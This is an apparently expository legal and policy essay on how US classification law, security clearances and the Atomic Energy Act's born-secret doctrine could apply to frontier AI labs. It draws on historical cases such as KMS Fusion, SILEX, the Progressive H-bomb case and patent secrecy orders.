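# Classification of AI lab information and government leverage through security clearances

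## What the US government can classify and what a security clearance is

Classified information is information that the US government has formally restricted to people with official permission to see it. Officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on the harm they expect from a leak. A security clearance is the government's finding that a person or company is fit to receive such information. Most people who hold one work for the government or its defense contractors. In the past few years, officials and researchers have asked whether the same rules could extend to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the government decided what those labs must keep secret and who inside them could know it, it might end up controlling the labs.

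The question has become practical because foreign governments spy on the labs. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the Justice Department announced on October 13, 2026 that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The labs have started building their own defenses. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

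These defenses probably fall short. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, summarizes another Financial Times report, from December 2026, that security reviews placed both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale devised by the research organization RAND. Level 3 should stop criminals but may not stop a capable state. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, said much the same on the record. She also argued that the labs would need more from the government, including access to classified threat assessments.

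The mildest deal a lab could accept is an assistance-only arrangement, in which the government helps with security but gains no right to use or direct the lab's models. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, already uses the language of help, making it policy to harden information systems by "working collaboratively with the private sector". On paper the lab gives up nothing, but part of the help comes as classified information, and the government decides which people at the lab may read it. If the head of security holds a clearance and the chief executive does not, the head of security cannot tell the chief executive the classified reasons for dropping a supplier or rebuilding a network.

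How much power this gives the government depends first on what it can classify. It can classify information on two legal bases, which differ on whether the information must have any connection to the government.

### The presidential order

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526, sets the general rules for classification. President Barack Obama signed it on December 29, 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises classification, issued new appeal procedures under it. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites the order as the source of the rules for all three levels of secrecy.

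An official can classify information under the order only if four conditions are met. The official must have original classification authority, which is written authorization from the president, or from someone the president has empowered, to make the initial decision to classify information. The US government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems related to national security, and scientific, technological or economic matters related to national security. Finally, the official must expect a leak to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

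An advanced AI model could satisfy the third and fourth conditions fairly easily, but the second is the obstacle. When a lab trains a model with its own money, on computers it owns or rents, the government does not own the model and nobody produced it for the government. The subject matter alone does not bring the model within the order, however dangerous a leak would be. Obama's order also repeats the second condition in its definition of "information".

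The order does not define the remaining term, "control". Read broadly, it could cover anything an agency has a copy of, so a lab that lent the government a model for a week of testing would have made the model classifiable. A narrower reading fits the text better. The definition of federal records covers material held by contractors, licensees and grantees where an agency controls it "under the terms of the contract, license, certificate, or grant". Control there is a legal power that comes from an agreement, so having a copy would not be enough. A lab would have trouble holding the government to this reading, though. The Attorney General interprets the order when an agency head asks, and Obama stated in the text that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A lab would have to sue on other grounds, such as the Constitution.

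The order's limits on motive have the same weakness. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or mistakes, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. An official who breaks these rules, even through negligence, risks a reprimand, suspension or removal. Under the White House order, only "authorized holders", people who already meet the conditions for access, can formally challenge a classification, so an employee who loses access also loses that route. Members of the public can still request a declassification review. Appeals from both challenges and review requests end at an interagency panel. ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline.

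Derivative classification extends an original classification decision to every later document that draws on the same information. Anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, must mark the new document to match the source. That person needs no classification authority and does not reassess whether disclosure would damage national security. Agencies also write classification guides that list which elements of a subject are classified, and applying a guide is also derivative classification.

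A security engineer at a lab might read a Secret report on a hacking group and then write colleagues a memo about which servers to protect first. If the memo restates what the report revealed about the group, it is Secret as soon as the engineer types it. The ownership condition doesn't protect the lab here, because the information still belongs to the government even though the words and the computer are the lab's. The order tells writers to put the classified portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest of the document can stay unclassified. This helps only to the extent that the engineer can separate the advice from the reason for it.

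### The Atomic Energy Act

The other basis for classification is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified. Where the Act and the 2009 order overlap, the Act prevails.

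Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* identifies two features that distinguish Restricted Data from every other kind of official secret. First, no one has to decide to classify the data. Data that fit the definition are secret from the moment they are created, a principle usually called "born secret" or "born classified", and the government's only power is to release them. Second, the government does not have to own the data. A private person with no government contract can create Restricted Data. The Act does not forbid that, but it forbids passing the data to anyone without authorization, and Quist notes that the creator might not be allowed to keep them either, for lack of a clearance.

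In practice, under rules the Department of Energy published in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such determination came in 2001. The determination is a check on officials and does not itself make the data secret, since by law they already were.

For an AI lab, the Act is therefore much stronger than the presidential order and much narrower. It can apply even to information the lab developed entirely with its own money. But a method for training better language models is not data about atomic weapons or nuclear material, and no official can bring it under the Act by ruling that it is.

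### Clearances and need to know

Under the White House order, a person may see classified information if an agency head or someone acting for one has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the particular information. The finding of eligibility is the personnel clearance. Atomic secrets have their own clearances, which the Atomic Energy Commission called Q, for full access, and L, for limited access to Confidential material.

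Access to classified information requires a need to know as well as a clearance, and the need to know can matter just as much. The order defines it more strictly than the everyday phrase suggests, as a determination "within the executive branch" that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A lab's own opinion that its chief scientist ought to see a report has no legal weight. The agency must conclude that showing the report to the chief scientist serves a government function, and it can decide differently for each person and each document. An official can therefore keep a lab executive uninformed without revoking anything or alleging misconduct.

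The order of the process also favors the agency, which must establish a need for access before it begins clearing someone and must keep the number of cleared people in line with its own mission needs. A lab therefore cannot get a hundred researchers cleared in advance in case the government later wants to share classified information with them.

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company may hold or work with classified information. The 2009 order does not define the term, but part of the reason for these clearances is the order's requirement that officials who send classified information outside the executive branch make sure it gets protection equivalent to what it would get inside. The detailed duties come from contract rules. Courts have seldom been willing to second-guess a decision to refuse or withdraw a clearance.

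### Five kinds of lab information

A lab's secrets do not all stand in the same position under these rules.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The presidential order does not cover weights from private training. It can cover weights that an agency pays a lab to train or adapt, because they are produced for the government. It can probably also cover weights trained on classified data. The order defines a document as recorded information in any medium, and derivative classification extends to information generated "in new form", so a file of weights from which a user could extract Secret reports would seem to qualify. The classification would apply to the adapted copy but not to the lab's original model.

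Testing before release is the harder case. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes the June 2026 arrangement, under which developers voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. Whether this sharing puts the weights under government control depends on the meaning of "control", which is undefined. On the narrower reading it does not, unless the lab signs terms that hand control over. The Atomic Energy Act requires no triggering event. If a model's weights contain weapons design data, the Act applies no matter who trained the model, and because nobody can easily remove those data from the weights, the restriction could extend to the whole file.

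Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, based on language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole these insights could save years of work. The insights are hard to guard because they are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

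The order's category of scientific and technological matters would cover many of these insights, but a lab's own discoveries, like its weights, fail the ownership condition. The more basic ones might also fall under the ban on classifying basic research. Classification would most likely reach a lab through its researchers, when one does a project under a defense contract or an agency shows a cleared researcher one of its own techniques. Any notes that restate the technique are then derivatively classified, and it becomes hard to say which of the researcher's later ideas draw on it. A contractor or grantee who develops something that seems to need classification must also protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A lab with no contract, license or grant has no such duty.

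Security needs also push labs toward clearances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the top two of their five protection levels would call for isolated facilities and personnel vetting to government standards, and that labs might not manage some of the measures without government help. Vetting staff does not make a lab's information classified, but agencies clear people only for access to classified information. A lab would therefore have to take on some classified work before it could use the clearance system, and could not use it just to check the backgrounds of staff who handle only company secrets.

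An AI lab would also have to get used to limiting each employee to the information their work requires, a principle called need to know. Quist traces the practice to civilian scientists of the early 1940s who wanted to convince the military that they could keep secrets. The Manhattan Project then applied it so strictly that it caused a significant delay at least once. By contrast, The Indian Express cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices as saying that anyone there with access to its code could initially see the technical details of many company projects.

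Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The government has a much easier path to classifying the results of these tests, because it often takes part in them. When an agency runs the test, or a lab runs it for the agency, the results are government information and fit the classification categories for weapons of mass destruction or for the capabilities of systems. Results can also be classified because the test itself is. Trump's June 2026 order directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and any report that reveals its contents would be derivatively classified, even if the lab's own staff wrote it. A lab that writes its own questions and runs them without the government keeps control of the results, except where a correct answer amounts to Restricted Data.

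Whether the government can classify a method for breaking encryption can depend on who develops it. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, as reported in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The agency and other officials said the danger was not immediate and widespread. Cryptology is one of the order's eight categories, and a method for breaking codes would surely pass the damage test. But if a company found such a method on its own and for its own purposes, the ownership condition would keep the method outside the order, and the agency would need the company's agreement or some other law.

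A lab's security design covers its network layout, access rules, guards and known weak points. The nuclear industry offers a close precedent. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, wanted to protect power companies' plans for guarding against sabotage. Quist recounts that the commission could classify government programs for safeguarding nuclear material, but not these plans, because they belonged to private licensees and concerned no government program. At the commission's request, Congress created a separate category of unclassified but protected "Safeguards Information" in 1980. If the presidential order did not cover a nuclear plant's security plans, it is hard to see how it would cover an AI company's.

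Information about a lab's security can become classified when the government helps the lab. If the NSA inspects a lab's network and writes up the holes it finds, it can classify the report because it produced it. Any part of the lab's own repair plan that repeats the findings then becomes classified too. The company could be unable to describe its own weaknesses to directors who lack clearances, or to an outside firm it wants to hire to fix them. By contrast, Anthropic could warn investors in its stock-market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities, a passage Constantin quotes, because that information was its own.

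Threat intelligence is the only kind of information on the list that a lab does not create. An agency collects and classifies it before briefing the lab, so it already meets every condition of the order, and no contract is needed to transfer anything to the government. The lab also has no say over how long it stays classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that the agency that classified a piece of intelligence also has the authority to declassify it. A security chief who wants to warn the lab's engineers must ask that agency to release a version they can read or to clear more of them.

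In an emergency, the White House order lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, if this is needed to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency head must tell as few people as possible and disclose as little as possible. An agency might use this power if it saw a foreign intelligence service stealing a model. The information stays classified afterwards, so the engineers who stopped the theft could not tell their colleagues what they had learned.

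## Privately created atomic secrets and the born-secret rule, 1946 to 2001

The US government has used the Atomic Energy Act more directly than any other law to claim secrecy over ideas it neither paid for nor owned. Between 1946 and 2001, officials invoked it over uranium centrifuges, laser fusion, a new way of enriching uranium, and a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. They sued only publishers. The companies involved needed data, permits or contracts from the government, and they mostly complied when officials told them to stop or accept conditions.

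### What the Act covers and punishes

The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have left basic science free and let a new agency restrict only the techniques for applying it. In an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described how senators abandoned that plan. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned the senators that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from passing on militarily valuable information that private people had discovered for themselves. The senators also could not draw a workable line between science and technique, so they put both into a single new category, Restricted Data.

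The category, which covers data on nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, has hardly changed since 1946. Quist's comparison shows that the 1954 Act, which is still in force, added the design of weapons, replaced "power" with "energy", and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to declassify data that they find can be published without "undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter and allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect national security at all. Neither definition specifies who produced the data, and government lawyers argued for decades about what that omission meant.

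Congress replaced the 1946 Act largely because private industry wanted to build nuclear power plants. Until then companies had received Restricted Data mostly as contractors on defense work. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program until 1975, also let some of them join study groups, and eighteen groups existed by December 1954. The new Act favored commercial nuclear power but, as Quist points out, did not expressly let companies have Restricted Data for commercial purposes. The commission therefore began issuing access permits in April 1955. A permit holder could use Restricted Data on civilian atomic energy in its own business, but it had to accept the commission's classification and security rules, and its staff needed clearances.

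The permits also let the commission postpone deciding whether the Act bound a company that had signed nothing. As long as every company with Restricted Data had signed a contract or a permit, the commission could enforce its rules as terms of an agreement.

The Act's criminal provisions make no such distinction on their face. They cover anyone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data with either of two states of mind, which Zhang and Henderson set out in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay on whether the Act reaches AI models. One is "intent to injure" the United States, and the other is merely "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure it. An intended or foreseeable advantage to a foreign nation also counts. The penalties are fines and imprisonment. Under the lower standard, prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant wished anyone harm, so a scientist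 or journalist with good motives can still be at risk.

The Act also allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate it. This gives the government a way to stop publication in advance, which American courts otherwise almost never permit.

### Private gas centrifuges in the 1960s

The commission doubted its power over private work from the start, and in July 1947 it asked the Justice Department for an opinion. Attorney General Tom Clark saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic research, whoever sponsored it. He also admitted that applying the Act to private activities would be difficult and suggested that Congress add the words "whatever the source of origin". The commission sent his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, but the committee did not act on it.

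The question became urgent in 1960 because of the gas centrifuge. This machine spins uranium gas rapidly in a cylinder, so that the heavier molecules crowd toward the wall and operators can draw off gas richer in uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The government's own plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas repeatedly through porous barriers and uses huge amounts of electricity. In a 1973 article, *Supplying enriched uranium*, Abajian and Fishman put the centrifuge's power use at 10 to 15 percent of diffusion's and explained that centrifuge plants could be economical at a small size.

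These features were selling points for a company, but officials saw that they could let another country hide a bomb factory. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces commission warnings that a secret enrichment plant would not be too difficult to build. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and the commission's chairman, John McCone, set out to work with Western European allies to place centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. According to the National Security Archive, McCone understood that the controls might fail but thought them "worth trying".

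Several American companies wanted to begin centrifuge research that year. The commission could not simply refuse, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and the United States wanted a large share of the world market in nuclear technology. The staff proposed access permits that would give companies the commission's centrifuge data. In return, a company would share all the technical data it produced with the commission. It would keep its inventions but license them to the government for government use, with royalties.

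The staff saw that a company that did not want the commission's data had no reason to accept this bargain. In November 1960 they proposed applying the conditions to every centrifuge permit, whether or not the company wanted government data, and a rule doing so took effect in April 1961. Hewlett reads this as an application of the born-secret idea, although nobody in the commission used the term. The rule made sense only if private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data.

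By 1964 the commission's own contractors had moved well ahead of the private companies, and the commission decided to cut off private access to its centrifuge data. It drafted a new regulation, Part 26, for data that companies produced on their own. The draft stated openly that Restricted Data included information from "any person", even one who had never taken part in a government atomic program. The staff also considered forbidding private people to share or receive centrifuge data at all, but rejected the idea because it would have raised too plainly the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

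The Justice Department doubted that the Act covered private data. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, of its Office of Legal Counsel, told the commission that he would expect Congress to be explicit about so drastic a step. He granted that the definition and the criminal provisions, read alone, could cover private data. But he thought the clause telling the commission to control the spread of Restricted Data was a statement of policy that gave it no power. The clause on security investigations referred to contractors and licensees, which suggested to him that the commission had no authority over anyone else. Franklin Parks, the commission's lawyer, admitted that these points had "substantial merit". He replied that Congress wrote the Act when the public was above all anxious to protect the secret of the bomb, and that every section should be read with that in mind.

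In a compromise, Justice officials accepted the regulation once the commission agreed to drop the references to criminal penalties, and the commission cited its power to seek injunctions instead. When the commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee objected that Restricted Data would be "born secret" while all other defense information was "born free". The committee called the lack of a limit in the definition "fragile support" for such a restriction on private people, and it thought the regulation violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The American Civil Liberties Union called the regulation a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens.

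Commission staff also considered a softer method, in which companies would sign contracts that involved no money but imposed the secrecy rules. The companies' consent would have removed the doubt about the Act. The general counsel's office rejected the idea, writing that forcing people into a contract was unorthodox and that companies might be treated unequally because the terms would depend on what each was willing to accept. In December 1967 the commission issued a narrower version of its regulations and repeated that it could lawfully control specific areas of private information.

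Quist records that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies with access permits to stop their private centrifuge research, and all four did. The companies nominally kept any inventions they had made but could no longer develop them. The government kept the technology and continued to fund it through contractors such as Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation.

A few years later the government wanted private companies back, on its own terms, because it did not want to pay for the new enrichment plants the country would need. From 1971 the commission gave seven selected companies, among them General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, access to its classified data on both diffusion and centrifuges. Vincent Abajian's company, Electro-Nucleonics, was another of the seven, so he had a stake in the conditions that he and Fishman complained about. They wrote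 that the commission still kept precise costs classified, which made it harder for companies to plan, and that any private plant would need a federal license and a review of how it protected classified information.

### KMS Fusion, from 1969

The next company came to the commission's attention because its scientist told the government what he had found. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, attended a 1968 conference in Novosibirsk where foreign scientists discussed heating fusion fuel with lasers. He then used government money to simulate a laser beam striking a tiny sphere of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. According to his account in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he had expected the laser to heat the fuel. In the simulation, the surface of the sphere boiled away so violently that it drove the rest inward, and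 the compressed fuel produced large numbers of neutrons, a sign of fusion.

Compression caused the trouble, because a hydrogen bomb also compresses its fusion fuel before igniting it. A bulletin that the Atomic Energy Commission (1969) issued to classification officers appears to rate as Secret any work on compressing plasma from outside in this way, while leaving heating with a focused beam unclassified. Brueckner's simulation had taken him from beam heating into compression.

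Brueckner informed the government in October 1969, according to Scienceline. By his account, commission security officials then came and ordered him to stop because his work was classified. He had meanwhile found a backer, Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS Industries, and the two appealed to the commission. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let them continue. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the commission had been strict but fair. Wellerstein, who had read Brueckner's letters from the period, says they give a different impression.

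Brueckner's papers indicate that the permission required everyone on the project to be an American citizen and barred anyone who had worked on military lasers, although Brueckner himself did not recall this. The commission also had a say over his patents. Its director of classification had encouraged him to file for them to protect his position. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the government then put one of his applications under a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the invention, from October 1970 to October 1974. His patent on fuel pellets, filed in July 1970, was not granted until October 1981.

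Meanwhile, physicists at Livermore, one of the government's weapons laboratories, published the idea of compressing fuel with lasers in the journal *Nature* in September 1972. Brueckner got no advance notice and was upset, since secrecy had kept him from publishing similar work. The government can declassify Restricted Data when it chooses, and its own laboratories were much better placed than a private company to persuade it to do so. Livermore may also have had the idea first. Ray Kidder, a physicist there, told Wellerstein that the laboratory had worked on it since about 1960.

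KMS did well at first. GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress, reported that the firm set up KMS Fusion in 1971, compressed its first targets in July 1973, and on May 1, 1974, produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, all with private money. Shortly afterwards it asked the commission for funds, and the two signed a $350,000 contract in February 1975. Larger projects followed. GAO (1978) found that KMS had fully complied with its 1976 and 1977 contracts and had made several unique contributions to the manufacture of fusion targets.

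KMS kept its laboratory and its patents, which Brueckner had to sign over when he left in 1974, but it ended up working for the government that had tried to stop it. Brueckner blamed the physics, because fusion turned out to need about a thousand times more laser energy than his team had calculated, and he said that finding new investors had become practically impossible. Secrecy was not the main reason the company turned to government work. KMS is an imperfect example of a privately created secret. Brueckner's first calculations had government funding, he had learned how hydrogen bombs work as a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953, and he conceded to Wellerstein that this knowledge had probably influenced his designs.

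### SILEX in 2001

On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) was Restricted Data. The Australian company Silex Systems had developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The determination was the first under the department's 1998 rules on privately generated data, and it is the clearest case of the government classifying a private invention.

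After such a determination, the company could still own and develop the process, but it could share the classified parts only with people the US government had authorized to receive them, and only the government could release those parts to the public. A company would also need a federal license to enrich uranium with the method in the United States. The government could therefore decide who worked on the technology without buying it or taking it over.

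SILEX was not the only case of its kind. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, had reported that it was, but later printed a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office, knew of at least one more case, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that the government had considered some of KMS's technology classified long before SILEX. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it whenever a method proved to work, so that it could give classification guidance. This left inventors to report their own work, and some may never have done so.

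### *United States v. The Progressive*

Publishers had fewer reasons than companies to cooperate, but the first one the commission approached did. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to withhold Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it". Morland had no access to secret documents. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, collected published material, and worked out which facts mattered and how they fitted together to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials asked a federal court in Wisconsin for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act.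 *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes the government's attempt to stop the article as unprecedented.

The government argued that Morland's sources made no difference, and it did not claim that he had stolen anything or seen a classified file. Its lawyers wrote that Restricted Data are secret from birth, so the article could contain them even if Morland had thought of everything himself. They also said that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American hydrogen bombs, and that some of his facts were available in scattered places but most of the Restricted Data were not available in that form.

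They also argued, more broadly, that even information that began in the public domain could become a secret if someone collected and combined it so that it threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the United States. The danger, they said, lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this theory, a writer could break the law by combining facts that were each legal to print. A court could accept that Morland had disclosed something new without accepting that a collection of old facts can be a secret.

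The magazine replied that its facts were available to any diligent reader and that other countries already had them or could get them. It cited *United States v. Heine*, a wartime espionage case about a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogs and conversations, all lawful sources. It also argued that the Act was unconstitutionally broad, because it put all data on the subject off limits regardless of where they came from or how widely known they were, and unconstitutionally vague, because an ordinary citizen had no fair way to know which data officials had declassified.

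Judge Robert Warren read the affidavits and sided with the government. He accepted that much of Morland's material was public, but he said the article contained "concepts that are vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that he could not find in the public record. He also reasoned that Morland had needed expertise to tell which public facts were relevant and to put them together. He held that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad, and he granted a preliminary injunction barring publication until a full trial. He thought that wrongly silencing a magazine would be grave, but that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

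Warren never expressly ruled on the born-secret principle, although the House Committee on Government Operations thought it arguable that he had tacitly accepted it. He also said little about intent. Zhang and Henderson observe that once he had concluded the article could injure the country, he seems to have assumed the publisher had reason to believe it would. If other courts did the same, the intent standard would protect very few people.

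In September 1979, another publication printed essentially the same information in material by a private citizen named Hansen. The government had also sued a student publisher in Berkeley to keep Hansen's material from appearing. Because the information was now public, officials dropped the *Progressive* case, and the injunction ended before the magazine got an appeal ruling. The Justice Department was still considering well into 1980 whether to prosecute anyone, and during that time Energy Department witnesses declined to answer many of the House committee's questions.

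The lawsuit had probably helped to spread the secret. The government usually made no comment on such articles, but to persuade Warren it filed an affidavit in which the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, stated that Morland had described the general principles correctly. This confirmed the article's accuracy for any foreign weapons designer who had been unsure of it. The House committee listed this among the questions that the government had never answered.

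### What the case leaves open

The case settles little as a precedent, because it produced only a temporary order from one trial judge, which does not bind other courts. It does show that a judge might enforce the Act against a publisher who had no contract, clearance or stolen documents. No appeals court has ruled on the order, so it remains uncertain whether the First Amendment allows the government to keep secret what a private person has worked out alone, or whether public facts can become secret when combined.

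The main obstacle for the government would be the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that such an order would require proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Several justices also gave weight to the fact that Congress had passed no law authorizing an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act does contain an injunction clause, which makes the government's position stronger than it was in 1971. But an article in the *George Washington Law Review*, which the House committee reprinted in 1980, found no sign that Congress had ever realized the clause might be used on newspapers. The article argued that courts should not read so serious a power into a law unless Congress had clearly said it wanted it.

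The same article contended that the Act fails because it is too broad. Its definition covers all data on producing nuclear material and energy, harmless or not, so it could deter people from debating nuclear policy. The article also distinguished explaining how a weapon works from urging someone to use one. It argued that if the law could punish an explanation because it makes harm easier, the same logic would cover formulas for nerve gas and instructions for making Molotov cocktails. The article concluded that even if the Act applied to private data, the Energy Department could not require private researchers to get clearances, and only the rules against espionage would apply to them. A clearance requirement would let officials control who does the research, while the espionage rules only restrict what people may disclose.

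Supporters of the rule argue that if a new discovery stayed public until an official had examined it, the discoverer could publish it before anyone in the government knew it existed. The Justice Department made this argument in the *Progressive* case, and it has some historical support. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. Quist suggests that German efforts to build a bomb might have gone differently if the scientists had seen the American result. The Energy Department told the House committee in 1980 that the rule was as vital in an age of terrorism and spreading nuclear weapons as it had been after the Second World War.

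The timing argument is much stronger for a new invention like SILEX than for an article like Morland's, because preventing the first disclosure of something only one company knows is feasible, while preventing a second or third person from working out a physical principle is much harder. The government had held the secret of the hydrogen bomb for more than 25 years when Morland, a journalist without a clearance, pieced together its main principles. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to design an atomic bomb, a simpler weapon, on paper. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work too.

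Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, proposed a compromise to the committee. Congress would exempt widely known information, whatever its source, even if no official had released it. He thought it "constitutionally unacceptable and in any event senseless" to prosecute people over material that had already come out. But his proposal would not have settled Morland's case, since Warren had found that the essential concepts were not public.

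The Energy Department opposed any major change and insisted that the Act had worked, because both courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the article had been published anyway and nobody had been charged. He asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true".

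## Secrecy orders and voluntary review in private cryptography, 1951 to 1985

Congress never passed a born-secret law for cryptography. When university researchers and small companies began to design strong codes in the 1970s, the NSA, which had dominated the field, had to rely on patent law, conditions on research grants, arms export rules, and persuasion.

### How a secrecy order works

The power to keep inventions in patent applications secret was the oldest of these tools, first used in 1917. Congress passed the present law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, during the Korean War, after President Harry Truman proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950. The act gave the Defense Department the authority it had repeatedly requested. In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that Congress had never worked out a reason for keeping inventions secret in peacetime.

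The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, applies only when someone files for a patent. If the government has no property interest in the invention, the Commissioner of Patents first considers whether publishing it might harm national security. If so, the commissioner must let the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other defense agency the president names inspect the application. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment.

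If an agency head then believes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The House committee found that the Patent Office could do little at this point except try to dissuade the agency by showing that someone had already published the idea. The heads of the defense agencies had delegated the decision to much lower-ranking officials. If the inventor has also applied for international protection, the office holds back that application too, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025).

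A secrecy order lasts one year. The commissioner must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders need no renewal during a war or declared emergency, and because Truman's emergency remained in effect, they continued without review until March 1979. Some orders remained in force after the information was declassified. The Air Force declassified a company's radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application for them lasted until February 1975.

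The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who discloses the invention anyway, or files for a patent abroad without permission, can forfeit the patent and any claim against the government, and risks a fine and prison.

An inventor whose application would otherwise have succeeded can ask the agency for compensation, either for the damage the order caused or for the government's use of the invention. The agency may settle or pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for more. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". It learned of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and the department had denied ten of them. Defense agencies argued that an order cost the inventor nothing if the inventor had meant to sell only to the government and the government did not want the invention.

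The Invention Secrecy Act covers private work that the presidential classification order does not. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 version of that order barred officials from classifying the results of private research unless the research drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Carter expressly left the Act unaffected, so an agency could still forbid an inventor to disclose work that the agency had no power to classify.

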